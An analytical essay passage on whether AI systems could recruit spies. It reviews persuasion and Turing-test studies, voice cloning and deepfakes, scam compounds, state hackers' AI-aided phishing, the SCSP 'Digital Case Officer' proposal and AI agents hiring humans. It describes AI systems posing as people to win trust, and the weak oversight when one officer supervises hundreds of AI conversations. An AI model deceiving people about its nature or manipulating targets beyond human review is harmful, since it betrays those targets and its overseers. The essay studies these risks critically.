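Telling participants that their partner was an AI system reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it. This fits accounts from users of companion apps, who know they are talking to software. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews in which users described AI companions that kept trying to intensify the relationship. One romance began after a woman asked her companion what it meant by thanking its "human partner" at the end of an essay. These relationships can last longer than a one-week experiment, but the users had sought company. A recruiter's target usually has not, although a person on a dating site may have.

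### Persuasion at machine speed

A case officer also has to change what people think and what they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The most persuasive debaters could win up to £1,000.

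The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
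| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI system's lead, but the lead fell to zero only when the researchers also limited the system to human length and speed. Normally it wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims persuaded people more, and it made little difference whether the claims were true.

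The same restriction made people rate the AI system as more human-like. An AI system that poses as a person therefore faces a trade-off, because instant replies with 300 words of statistics do not seem to come from a friend. The AI system in the Gressel study wrote short, informal messages, so it probably did not win people's trust by giving them many facts. These results matter more for a recruiter who wants to argue a target out of a belief, and none of the agents described so far needed much argument.

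The AI systems' advantage held when people were asked to give away real money. Either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21 pence more.

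When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fits Douglas London's remark that a good case officer recruits the agent again at every meeting. An AI system could easily repeat the conversation every day, but the experiment did not test whether repetition would sustain the effect.

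### Passing as a person in text

The classic test of whether a machine can pass as human is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen with nearly 500 people. After five minutes of text chat with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when it did not. The models that passed also passed a second version that lasted 15 minutes.

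Intelligence services often recruit in languages other than English, where models have less text to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language, but it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide. The sample is too small to rule out that Finns have some ability to tell the two apart, but it shows that many can't. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on style, because they took slang as a sign of a human and the model used it too. They did better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes.

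By contrast, in an older test with no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2025). That model was from the GPT-4 generation, so the result may be out of date. But the development stage of a recruitment has no time limit either, and a target has months to notice something odd. A model might also struggle to pass as a specialist. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about being afraid. A target in a radar institute might notice a similar failing in a supposed fellow engineer.

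In all these tests the judges knew that one of the two was a machine. Someone who receives a friendly message has no such warning, and suspecting everyone gives them little protection because they still can't tell which contact to report. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes online discussions that sometimes included an AI participant. When no AI was present, 61 percent of the people still believed that somebody in the discussion was one, and the figure was hardly higher when an AI did take part.

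### Cloned voices

People often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played short recordings to 604 people. One group heard a real speaker followed by a clone of the same voice, and thought they were the same person about 80 percent of the time. A second group judged whether single recordings were real, and recognised the clones about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Listeners did better with longer and unscripted recordings, but most of the clips lasted only a few seconds.

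Other studies disagree about how well people can detect AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to scam calls and did worse than guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners caught 73 percent of fakes, but still concludes that people cannot reliably detect them by ear. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports the more cautious finding that cloned voices can pass for human ones but, unlike some AI-generated faces, do not seem more human than the real thing.

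All of these people heard recordings. A case officer on the telephone also has to respond to the other person, and the evidence on live conversation is much less favourable to machines. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine AI systems that listen and speak, then asked 397 others whether the second voice in each dialogue was human. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems made sense and remembered what the other person had said, but their rhythm, emphasis and expression of feeling revealed that they were machines.

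The listeners made these judgments by September 2025, and voice systems have had more than a year to improve since. But if the gap persists, it affects the moments when services have relied on the telephone. When John Guilsher first reassured Tolkachev by telephone, his calm delivery probably mattered at least as much as his words.

### Avatars and borrowed faces

On a live video call, a machine can generate the whole person, including the face, the voice and the words, or it can put someone else's face over that of a real person, who does the talking.

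Fully artificial people were still unconvincing on video in early 2026. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI avatars without telling them in advance. Afterwards 80.5 percent said they had realised within ten seconds, and only two people said they never had. These figures probably overstate how well people spotted the avatars, because the question told them that their partner was an AI system, and few people like to admit they were fooled for ten minutes. Participants mentioned odd movements, expressions and tones of voice. The avatars also took almost four seconds on average to answer, while people in conversation take about a quarter of a second. The avatars were stock characters from two companies, and some ran on older or smaller language models, so an intelligence service with more money could do better.

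Face-swapping avoids most of these problems because a human supplies the conversation. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), software can do it live from a single public photograph on an ordinary graphics card. That study tested whether random requests, such as turning the head or covering part of the face, help detection software expose a swap, not how often an ordinary person on a call would notice one. The nearest evidence on that question comes from still pictures and recordings. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of AI-generated faces and finds that untrained people often do hardly better than guessing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid write that people barely beat chance in some studies of recorded video but got at least 80 percent right in a large one on faked political speeches.

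In at least one fraud, which *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes as widely reported, a fake face passed for a company's chief financial officer on a live video call, and a transfer of $25 million followed. In RASCLS terms, the fraud relied on authority that already existed, since employees expect a finance chief to order payments.

A recruiter can rarely borrow authority in this way, because the target has never seen the case officer. Impersonation would be more useful after recruitment. Someone who could copy a handler's face and voice might be able to take over that handler's agent or test the agent's loyalty. The KGB used a signal in a similar deception when it caught Tolkachev's case officer. Hanssen and his handlers guarded against impostors by mentioning details that only the real correspondents would know. Because faces can be faked, such details may be better proof of identity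 than a video link.

One reason to use video was that a live face was fairly good evidence that a particular person was there. As more people learn how easy a live face is to fake, a cautious target will be less convinced by a video call from someone who claims to represent the CIA.

### Who makes the final request

Gressel and colleagues also looked at how real scam organisations divide the work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking victims whom the syndicates forced to work, and 30 were more senior.

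In one scam division in Myanmar, about 260 of the roughly 300 staff (87 percent) made first contact with strangers and won their trust. The other 40 or so handled strategy, technology, money laundering and the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums. The paper's summary applies the 87 percent to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division.

All 34 people the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Victims who wanted to check that the person was real routinely got a short video call with a swapped face, after which the conversation went back to text. Nobody described an AI system that ran the trust-building stage by itself. The insiders' main explanation was that coerced workers were cheaper than the software. That is a reason to expect automation as prices fall,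 and it is not evidence that machines couldn't do the work.

Insiders gave a different reason for leaving the last stage to senior people. That stage is short and decisive, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The person doing it has to improvise, notice the victim's mood and respond to resistance at once. Richard Holm waited until a meeting to make the pitch for much the same reasons.

Unlike Holm, who wanted to be in the room, the syndicates' senior staff work remotely and never meet their victims. Their practice suggests that an experienced human should make the decisive request, but not that they need to be physically present. It is also evidence only of what managers believe, since none of them seems to have compared how well senior staff and an AI system make that request.

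The two requests also differ in content. A scam victim thinks they are making a good investment with someone they love or trust, and the deception works only while they believe this. In an ordinary pitch, the target has to learn that they are being asked to spy. That discovery may end the trust an AI system has built under a false identity, and may make the target angry. A recruiter can avoid this problem by never making a pitch, which may be what happened to Slater, but then the service has someone who leaks rather than an agent who follows security instructions.

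In a text conversation, a senior scammer can replace a junior one without the victim noticing. Case officers who meet an agent in person can't do this, because the agent sees that someone new has taken over. An AI system could likewise hand a text conversation to a case officer without the target noticing.

### An app is not a state secret

This evidence may not apply to recruiting spies, because installing a puzzle game carries little risk, while a person who spies can lose their freedom or their life. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that their compliance rates reflect trust in a low-stakes setting and do not predict how much money people would lose.

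The best evidence for the objection comes from a second large experiment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems talk to British adults for about seven minutes about a real petition, which people could then sign with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI system that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. If that holds more widely, a high score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence that someone will act. The researchers describe signing a petition as fairly undemanding and leave open whether their results would carry over to more serious acts.

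Some people take serious risks for a stranger they know only by text. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Jinchao Wei photographed his ship for a man he had already recognised as a spy. Humans ran the scams and recruited Wei, so these cases don't show whether a machine could persuade people to take such risks.

Another problem with the objection is that most recruiters look for somebody who is already inclined to say yes, rather than trying to talk a loyal person into treason. In the petition experiment, the AI systems' effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The systems also changed opponents' minds, but this produced few signatures. A machine that is good at moving sympathisers to act would be of little use against a contented official, but of more use with someone like Tolkachev, who was sympathetic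 for years before he acted.

A case officer also starts with a small request rather than asking for treason. Burkett's classic first step is an internal telephone directory, and the app is a little like that, a small favour for a friend. But the person who hands over the directory has probably broken a rule and knows it, while the volunteers had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong. The experiment stops just short of the first step that would matter to an intelligence service. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers go much further, so the first good evidence that a machine can persuade someone to take that step may come from a prosecution.

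## The digital case officer proposal and the work that still needs people

In September 2025 an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), urged US intelligence agencies to start building AI systems that help recruit agents. Its paper, *The Digital Case Officer*, came out of a series of workshops and draws only on unclassified sources. The contributors include four former CIA employees, a former staff director of the Senate intelligence committee, and two people from Anthropic, which sells the kind of model such a system would run on.

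SCSP's proposal covers most of the recruitment cycle. An AI system would search large amounts of data for people with access and rank them. It would then assess their likely motives, a step for which SCSP cites Burkett's article and the MICE list. In the development stage, it would hold friendly conversations under an invented identity, for months if necessary and with hundreds of people at once. It would also help prepare the pitch. Once someone agreed to spy, it would give them security advice, watch for signs of stress and adjust their pay.

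The list leaves out turnover and termination. An AI system might make turnover easier, since it wouldn't move to another country after three years and the agent could keep talking to the same invented person. Termination is harder to automate because it can require people on the ground. SCSP accepts that a service owes its agents protection after their work ends, and that this can include getting them or their families out if they are about to be exposed.

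SCSP is inconsistent about how much of this is possible today. Its summary claims that AI "can now augment every phase" of recruitment, but its technology chapter describes what might be possible "if technology were the only limit". SCSP also recommends that agencies launch pilot projects and begin testing, which they would hardly need to do if the capability were already proven. As evidence that criminals already use chatbots on a large scale, SCSP cites a survey in which more than one person in three knew someone who had been approached by a chatbot posing as a human. The survey relies on people recognising chatbots, which they do badly, and the figure doesn't show how often the approaches succeeded. SCSP's claims about recruitment are therefore best read as a forecast for the next few years.

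### The ALMOND story

SCSP illustrates the idea with a short story written by a language model and set in 2028. A case officer works with an AI system called MARA, which picks out a mid-career researcher at a foreign ministry, codenamed ALMOND, whose online activity suggests ethical doubts and frustration at work. The officer approves contact, and MARA writes to ALMOND anonymously on a technical message board. After about a week of exchanges, ALMOND is willing to keep talking and suggests a secure way to do so.

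At that point the officer takes over. She reads the conversation and MARA's analysis, then meets ALMOND while posing as a visiting corporate recruiter. MARA helps her prepare, prompts her through a wearable device during the meeting, and drafts the report afterwards. Later it detects that ALMOND's device has connected to a network linked to cyber-espionage, and the officer agrees to wait before going further. That evening MARA finds signs that a hostile AI system may have manipulated ALMOND's online presence.

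This last detail undermines the rest of the story. If another service shaped the posts that led MARA to ALMOND, the researcher may be a dangle. A service that knows its rivals look for unhappy officials online can easily plant some. SCSP expects adversaries to set such traps and sensibly recommends that a separate counterintelligence officer check each operation, but in the story the warning comes only after the officer has shown ALMOND her face.

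The story also stops well before ALMOND becomes an agent. It covers spotting, assessment and the start of development, but not the pitch, the first document or handling. Of the five things a meeting can do, the officer's meeting clearly achieves only the first, which is letting her watch ALMOND. She can't prove who is behind the approach while posing as a corporate recruiter, and the conversation is hardly off the record if MARA is following it through her device. She hands nothing over, and ALMOND doesn't yet know there is anything to fear.

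### Decisions kept for people

SCSP's main safeguard is "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires that everything the system does can be traced to a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. Under SCSP's rules, people would make the final choice of whom to target and formally decide whether to recruit them. They would also approve high-risk tasks for agents and any step that carries serious legal, diplomatic or moral risk. The system would log every message, and a named officer, such as the CIA's chief in the country concerned, would answer for each operation.

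Much of this matches existing practice, since junior case officers already need approval from senior ones. But a recruitment may never include a formal decision to go ahead. The published messages to David Slater contain no such decision, and an AI system with permission to chat could take a recruitment just as far by asking someone how their meetings had gone.

SCSP suggests that a person should approve any task above a certain level of risk, such as one involving physical activity or classified information. Burkett's classic first step, asking for the internal telephone directory, might fall below that level because a directory need not be classified. A stricter rule would require approval before the system asked for anything the target's employer would not want to share, but it would slow the system down, and SCSP would have to weigh that against the scale it hopes for.

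Scale also makes supervision harder. SCSP expects one officer to oversee dozens of these conversations and says an AI system could run hundreds. An officer who spent an eight-hour day reading 200 conversations would have less than two and a half minutes for each. In practice she would read the ones the system marked as important, so her control would depend heavily on its judgment. SCSP proposes that the system record a short reason for each message it sends, which would help her check its work only if she had time to read the reasons.

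### Rapport with hundreds of people

SCSP contradicts itself about trust. It calls persuading someone to betray their country "a complex psychological and emotional process that an algorithm cannot perform", but it also describes an AI system that makes small talk with dozens of candidates "until trust is established", while they come to see it as an unusually understanding friend.

The two claims are compatible if they refer to different levels of trust. Someone may trust a stranger enough to complain about their boss every evening, but not enough to risk prison. In the text-conversation experiments, AI systems did well at winning something like the first level of trust, and nobody tested the second. SCSP's proposal to use software for the early conversations and people for the serious ones is a reasonable response to that evidence, but the evidence does not establish its claim that deep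 trust will "always require a human".

SCSP also worries that an AI system might exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love with a target, because software feels no empathy or remorse. But it also recommends that the system detect a target's anxiety and respond with simulated warmth, without explaining what limits that warmth should have. Human recruiters can feel empathy and remorse, and some have still used honey traps. A clear rule, and a supervisor willing to enforce it, would probably protect targets better than a recruiter's remorse.

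### Moore and the case for human contact

SCSP cites Richard Moore, then head of SIS (MI6), as its authority on the special nature of this bond. Moore's *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, given in Prague, was partly about "the human factor" in the age of AI. He spoke of an "extraordinary bond that allows one person genuinely to confide in another" and called the relationship "stubbornly human".

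Moore also argued that AI would make human agents more valuable, because it would gather everything that was openly available and leave the real secrets out of reach. The Independent's *Britain’s MI6 intelligence chief says AI won’t replace the need* quotes him as saying that agents can also "influence decisions inside a government or terrorist group". This argument is convincing, but it concerns the people who spy rather than the people who recruit them. An official with access to a cabinet meeting would be just as useful to a service if an AI system had recruited them.

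Only the remark about the bond bears on the recruiter's job. Moore ran a service that depends on such bonds, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he also had reasons to express it publicly. Potential agents may have been listening, and a service that wants people to risk their lives would not want them to think a machine might answer. Moore also said that British spies were already using AI to hamper Russia's arms supply, as Lawless (2023) reports in *British spies using AI to disrupt flow of weapons to Russia*.

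A report that former CIA officers in SCSP's workshops worked on makes a more specific case for contact. It says an agent in danger "may have a powerful psychological need" to deal directly with their case officer, which encrypted apps cannot meet. Some veteran officers and their agents may therefore resist relying too much on technology. Adolf Tolkachev fits the description of an agent with this need, but Robert Hanssen, who refused every meeting, does not. Only some agents seem to have the need, and a service may not know whether a particular agent does until that agent is frightened.

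### Cameras, phones and stored data

Agents may want to meet their case officers, but meeting has become more dangerous. Cameras, phones, bank cards and websites now create records of almost everyone, which American officials call "ubiquitous technical surveillance." SCSP argues that these records defeat several of the case officer's traditional precautions.

The hours that David Rolph spent checking for followers in Moscow would achieve little in a city full of cameras, because they would record the whole journey. Leaving a phone at home can also attract attention, because the phone suddenly goes quiet. Facial recognition can match an officer travelling under a false name with an old photograph online. Services can also keep the data for years, so a later search by a person or software may reveal a meeting that went unnoticed at the time.

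According to SCSP, the FBI puts this kind of surveillance in its highest category of risk to its own work. The Justice Department's inspector general has called the bureau's response "disjointed and inconsistent".

Hackers can also get hold of some of these records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to automate much of its hacking, while people chose the targets. The hackers accessed live camera streams and broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, then used information about the guests to choose further targets. Anthropic presents this as a case of hacking, not of catching agents, but hotels are a natural place for a case officer to meet a travelling official. A hostile service that can see the guest list and the cameras would have a good chance of noticing the meeting.

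But surveillance also makes remote contact riskier, as the recruiter's chat logs in the Chinese case of "Li" showed. SCSP itself points out that some of the people a service most wants to reach avoid electronic communication for security reasons, so an AI system can't write to them. The growth of surveillance is therefore a good reason to hold fewer meetings, though it gives less support for trusting messages.

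The problem also depends heavily on who controls the cameras, and it is worst for a CIA officer in Moscow or Beijing. A service that can wait for an official to travel, or bring them to its own territory as Iran did with Moti Maman, may still be able to meet them fairly safely.

### If the friend was a machine

SCSP warns that an agent might discover that they had risked their life after confiding in software. It calls the potential for psychological harm "immense" and expects that the agent would probably stop cooperating, though this is a prediction and SCSP gives no example of it happening. In the experiment on closeness, the people who knew that their partner was an AI system had known from the start, so they had much less reason to be angry than someone who learned it after two years of dangerous work.

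Case officers already deceive their agents a good deal. They use false names and invented jobs, and they praise agents partly because praise works. An agent who discovers this may feel used, even by a human officer.

But a human officer who lies about their name still has to turn up to meetings, takes some risk to get there, and may worry about the agent. The agent who told his case officer he would think of him every day expected the officer to think of him too, if only once or twice a month. An AI system could store every word he wrote without any person reading it. If he had kept going because he believed somebody understood what he was risking, he would have been wrong about what mattered most to him.

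The service would also have practical problems. A betrayed agent knows what the service asked for and how it kept in touch, and might tell counterintelligence officers in exchange for leniency.

The early handover in the ALMOND story limits this harm, because a person takes over before ALMOND runs any serious risk. But the officer inherits a friendship she did not build, and she must either hide how it began for as long as the case lasts or tell ALMOND the truth and hope the relationship survives. SCSP says Western services generally make sure their agents understand the risks they are taking. The story doesn't address the harder question of whether ALMOND should also learn who or what wrote the first messages.

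### What services and hackers were doing in 2026

Reported practice in 2026 is much narrower than SCSP's forecast. Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) describes the closest match to MARA. It reported in October that several European services were testing an AI tool on data from Bauman University in Moscow, which trains officers for Russian military intelligence. The tool can help the services pinpoint possible recruits inside Russia's services, which would be spotting. The account comes from a single trade publication, and although the testing shows interest, it doesn't establish that the services have found anyone.

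Another case involves the first approach. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a few accounts, probably in China, had used its models to write emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The accounts also asked about face-swapping software, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the emails claimed to come from a consultancy in Hong Kong. The offer resembles the consulting work that drew in Korbein Schultz, the Army analyst. But draft emails don't prove that an intelligence service was behind the accounts, or that anyone accepted.

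Most of the other documented uses are by state hackers, whose work overlaps with a case officer's even though they want passwords, files or money rather than an agent. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that AI was making hackers more productive at researching and deceiving targets. One North Korean group that typically poses as corporate recruiters used Google's Gemini model to profile valuable targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. KnowBe4's *Nation-State Threat Actors Incorporate AI to Streamline Attacks* (2026) quotes Google's researchers on "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation with the target before tricking them, instead of relying on a single message as ordinary phishing does.

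By October, hackers could produce a recruiter disguise quickly. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a North Korean group posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June, each with its own websites and social media profiles. The article summarises *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), in which Microsoft rates the country's hackers as advanced users of AI but concludes that people still direct the operations. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to impersonate recruiters and analyse what they had stolen.

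The FBI says hackers linked to North Korea used fake video calls to help steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). This is good evidence that fake video can deceive people who have a lot to lose. However, the callers had to keep up the deception only until the theft was done, while a case officer would have to keep it up for years.

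North Korea also tries to get inside companies without recruiting anyone, by having its own people apply for jobs under false identities. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reports that Amazon's count of such attempts has roughly doubled in a year, and that applicants use AI to make their false work histories harder to spot. If this works, the service gains access without having to persuade an insider to betray an employer. The method can't provide the access that a general or a cabinet minister has, because those posts aren't filled through job applications.

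The table compares SCSP's forecast with these reports.

| Stage | What SCSP expects AI to do | Reported use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Search data and rank people with access | European services testing a tool on Russian data; hackers researching targets |
| Assessing | Work out motives from online traces | Hackers profiling targets for their own campaigns |
| Developing | Hold hundreds of long conversations under invented identities | Draft invitations to paid consultations; conversations that lead to theft |
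| Recruiting | Help prepare a personal pitch, with a person deciding | None in these reports |
| Handling | Give security advice, watch for stress, adjust pay | None in these reports |
| Turnover or termination | Nothing specific | None in these reports |

The empty rows are weak evidence that nobody has tried. A service that had recruited an agent with an AI system would keep it secret. Companies such as OpenAI and Google mainly see how people use the companies' own models, so they could miss a service running a different model on its own computers. Still, the reports don't support the idea that AI systems were already recruiting and running agents in 2026.

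### Strangers for hire

An AI system that did all the talking still could not carry a package or look inside a building. It could pay someone to do so, as the handlers on Telegram did. RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, lets software post paid tasks for people. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7 percent) came through programmatic channels, which are connections designed for software rather than people using a web page. Forty-seven came through a standard connection between AI systems and outside tools, and 52 through other software.

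People may have been behind some of the 99 programmatic postings, since a person can use a programmatic channel too, or tell an AI system exactly what to write. Mehta and Deshkumar did find signs of automation. About 42 percent of the programmatic postings appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17 percent of those from the website, and one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. They call the programmatic share, 32.7 percent, a lower bound because software can also operate a web browser and pass for a human user. But it is a lower bound on automated postings only if people wrote very few of the 99 themselves, which the data can't establish. The share fell to about 24 percent after the launch week.

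The median pay was $25 per worker. Most tasks could be done from anywhere, and only 14 required a particular location. One of these, posted by an account called "Clawdia", was to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A less innocent posting offered $60 an hour to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. Another asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about one posting in six to be relevant to security, and simple filters would have caught these with a single false alarm.

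Few of the tasks seem to have led to work. Of the 303 postings, 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. All 303 together offered 12,049 places, since one posting can be for hundreds of people. The study lists 295 of these places as filled, or 2.4 percent, though one of its tables gives 0.8 percent. Even among the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients took the work and never paid. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A single test can't show how common this is, and some of the early postings may have been jokes or experiments.

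The typical posting on the marketplace received 29 applications, so an AI system with money to spend could probably find somebody to carry a parcel across a city. However, the marketplace is very new and provides little evidence that the person would deliver the parcel.

### What a hired stranger cannot do

A courier of this kind would have one advantage over a case officer, because counterintelligence services know and follow many of the officers who work at embassies but have no reason to follow someone who delivers parcels for $25. A hired stranger could have walked unnoticed into the parks where Russian officers left packages for Hanssen.

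The KGB would still have been unwise to use a hired courier. The $50,000 it once left for Hanssen was two thousand times the median pay on RentAHuman, and a curious courier might have looked inside the package. A courier could also tell the police where the hiding place was, or lead them to it without knowing. Splitting the job among several people would reduce what each knew, but the service would have more people to worry about.

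The bigger limit is that hired strangers lack access, so they can help a service communicate with an agent but can't replace one. A stranger could not have got past the guard at Tolkachev's institute, let alone signed secret documents out of its library. More money would not change this, because the service would then need to bribe or deceive someone inside, which is the recruitment problem it started with.

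A stranger also couldn't do much of what a case officer does at a meeting. Someone hired that morning can't judge whether an agent has changed since last month, and can't prove that a particular service sent them. Meeting someone unfamiliar would probably make a frightened agent more frightened. Of the five things a meeting can do, a stranger could reliably do only part of the fourth, the exchange of money and equipment, and only if the service could accept losing them.

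### Who answers for the crime

If an AI system hires someone for a task that turns out to be part of a crime, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines this problem mainly under UK law. The AI system cannot be guilty, because the law treats it as property and it has no legal capacity for intent. The worker's guilt depends on what they knew. Lawyers call a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an "innocent agent", a term unrelated to espionage. In an old case that Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

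Krook asks whether the user, the developer, the worker and the AI system would be liable in each of five scenarios, including a user who intends a crime, a user nobody can identify, and an AI system that breaks the law in pursuit of a legal goal. Of the 20 outcomes, only one is a clear yes, for the user who intends a crime. Ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. Five of those nine are the AI system itself, once in each scenario, so the count overstates the gap in liability. The true gap is the case in which the user meant no harm, the developer could not have foreseen it, and the worker knew nothing.

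Espionage fits the scenario of the unidentified user better. A foreign intelligence officer who gives an AI system criminal instructions would be guilty if a court could reach them, but it rarely can. Developers would probably escape conviction too, since they could argue that somebody had misused their product. The worker is then the only person the police can find, and Krook notes that this could tempt the authorities to look for a way to convict them. Dylan Earl's case ended in much the same way, though it didn't involve an AI system.

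The Leyton arsonists were not innocent in this sense, since anyone who sets fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime, whoever ordered it. Someone who photographs a street or moves a sealed parcel may not know that they are doing anything wrong. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 postings described the client as human, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels, so workers could not tell whether software had hired them.

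Krook proposes strict liability, which allows a court to convict without proof of intent or carelessness. It would apply to users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and to developers for harm to the public. This makes some sense for developers, because they can improve their safeguards and pay for the damage. In an espionage case, holding workers strictly liable would mostly punish people who earned $25 and understood the least, and it would not deter an officer abroad.

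For American agencies, SCSP would fill the gap by making one officer responsible for everything the AI system does. That officer would answer to Congress and internal reviewers. A courier arrested in another country would still have to convince a court there that the parcel had seemed harmless.
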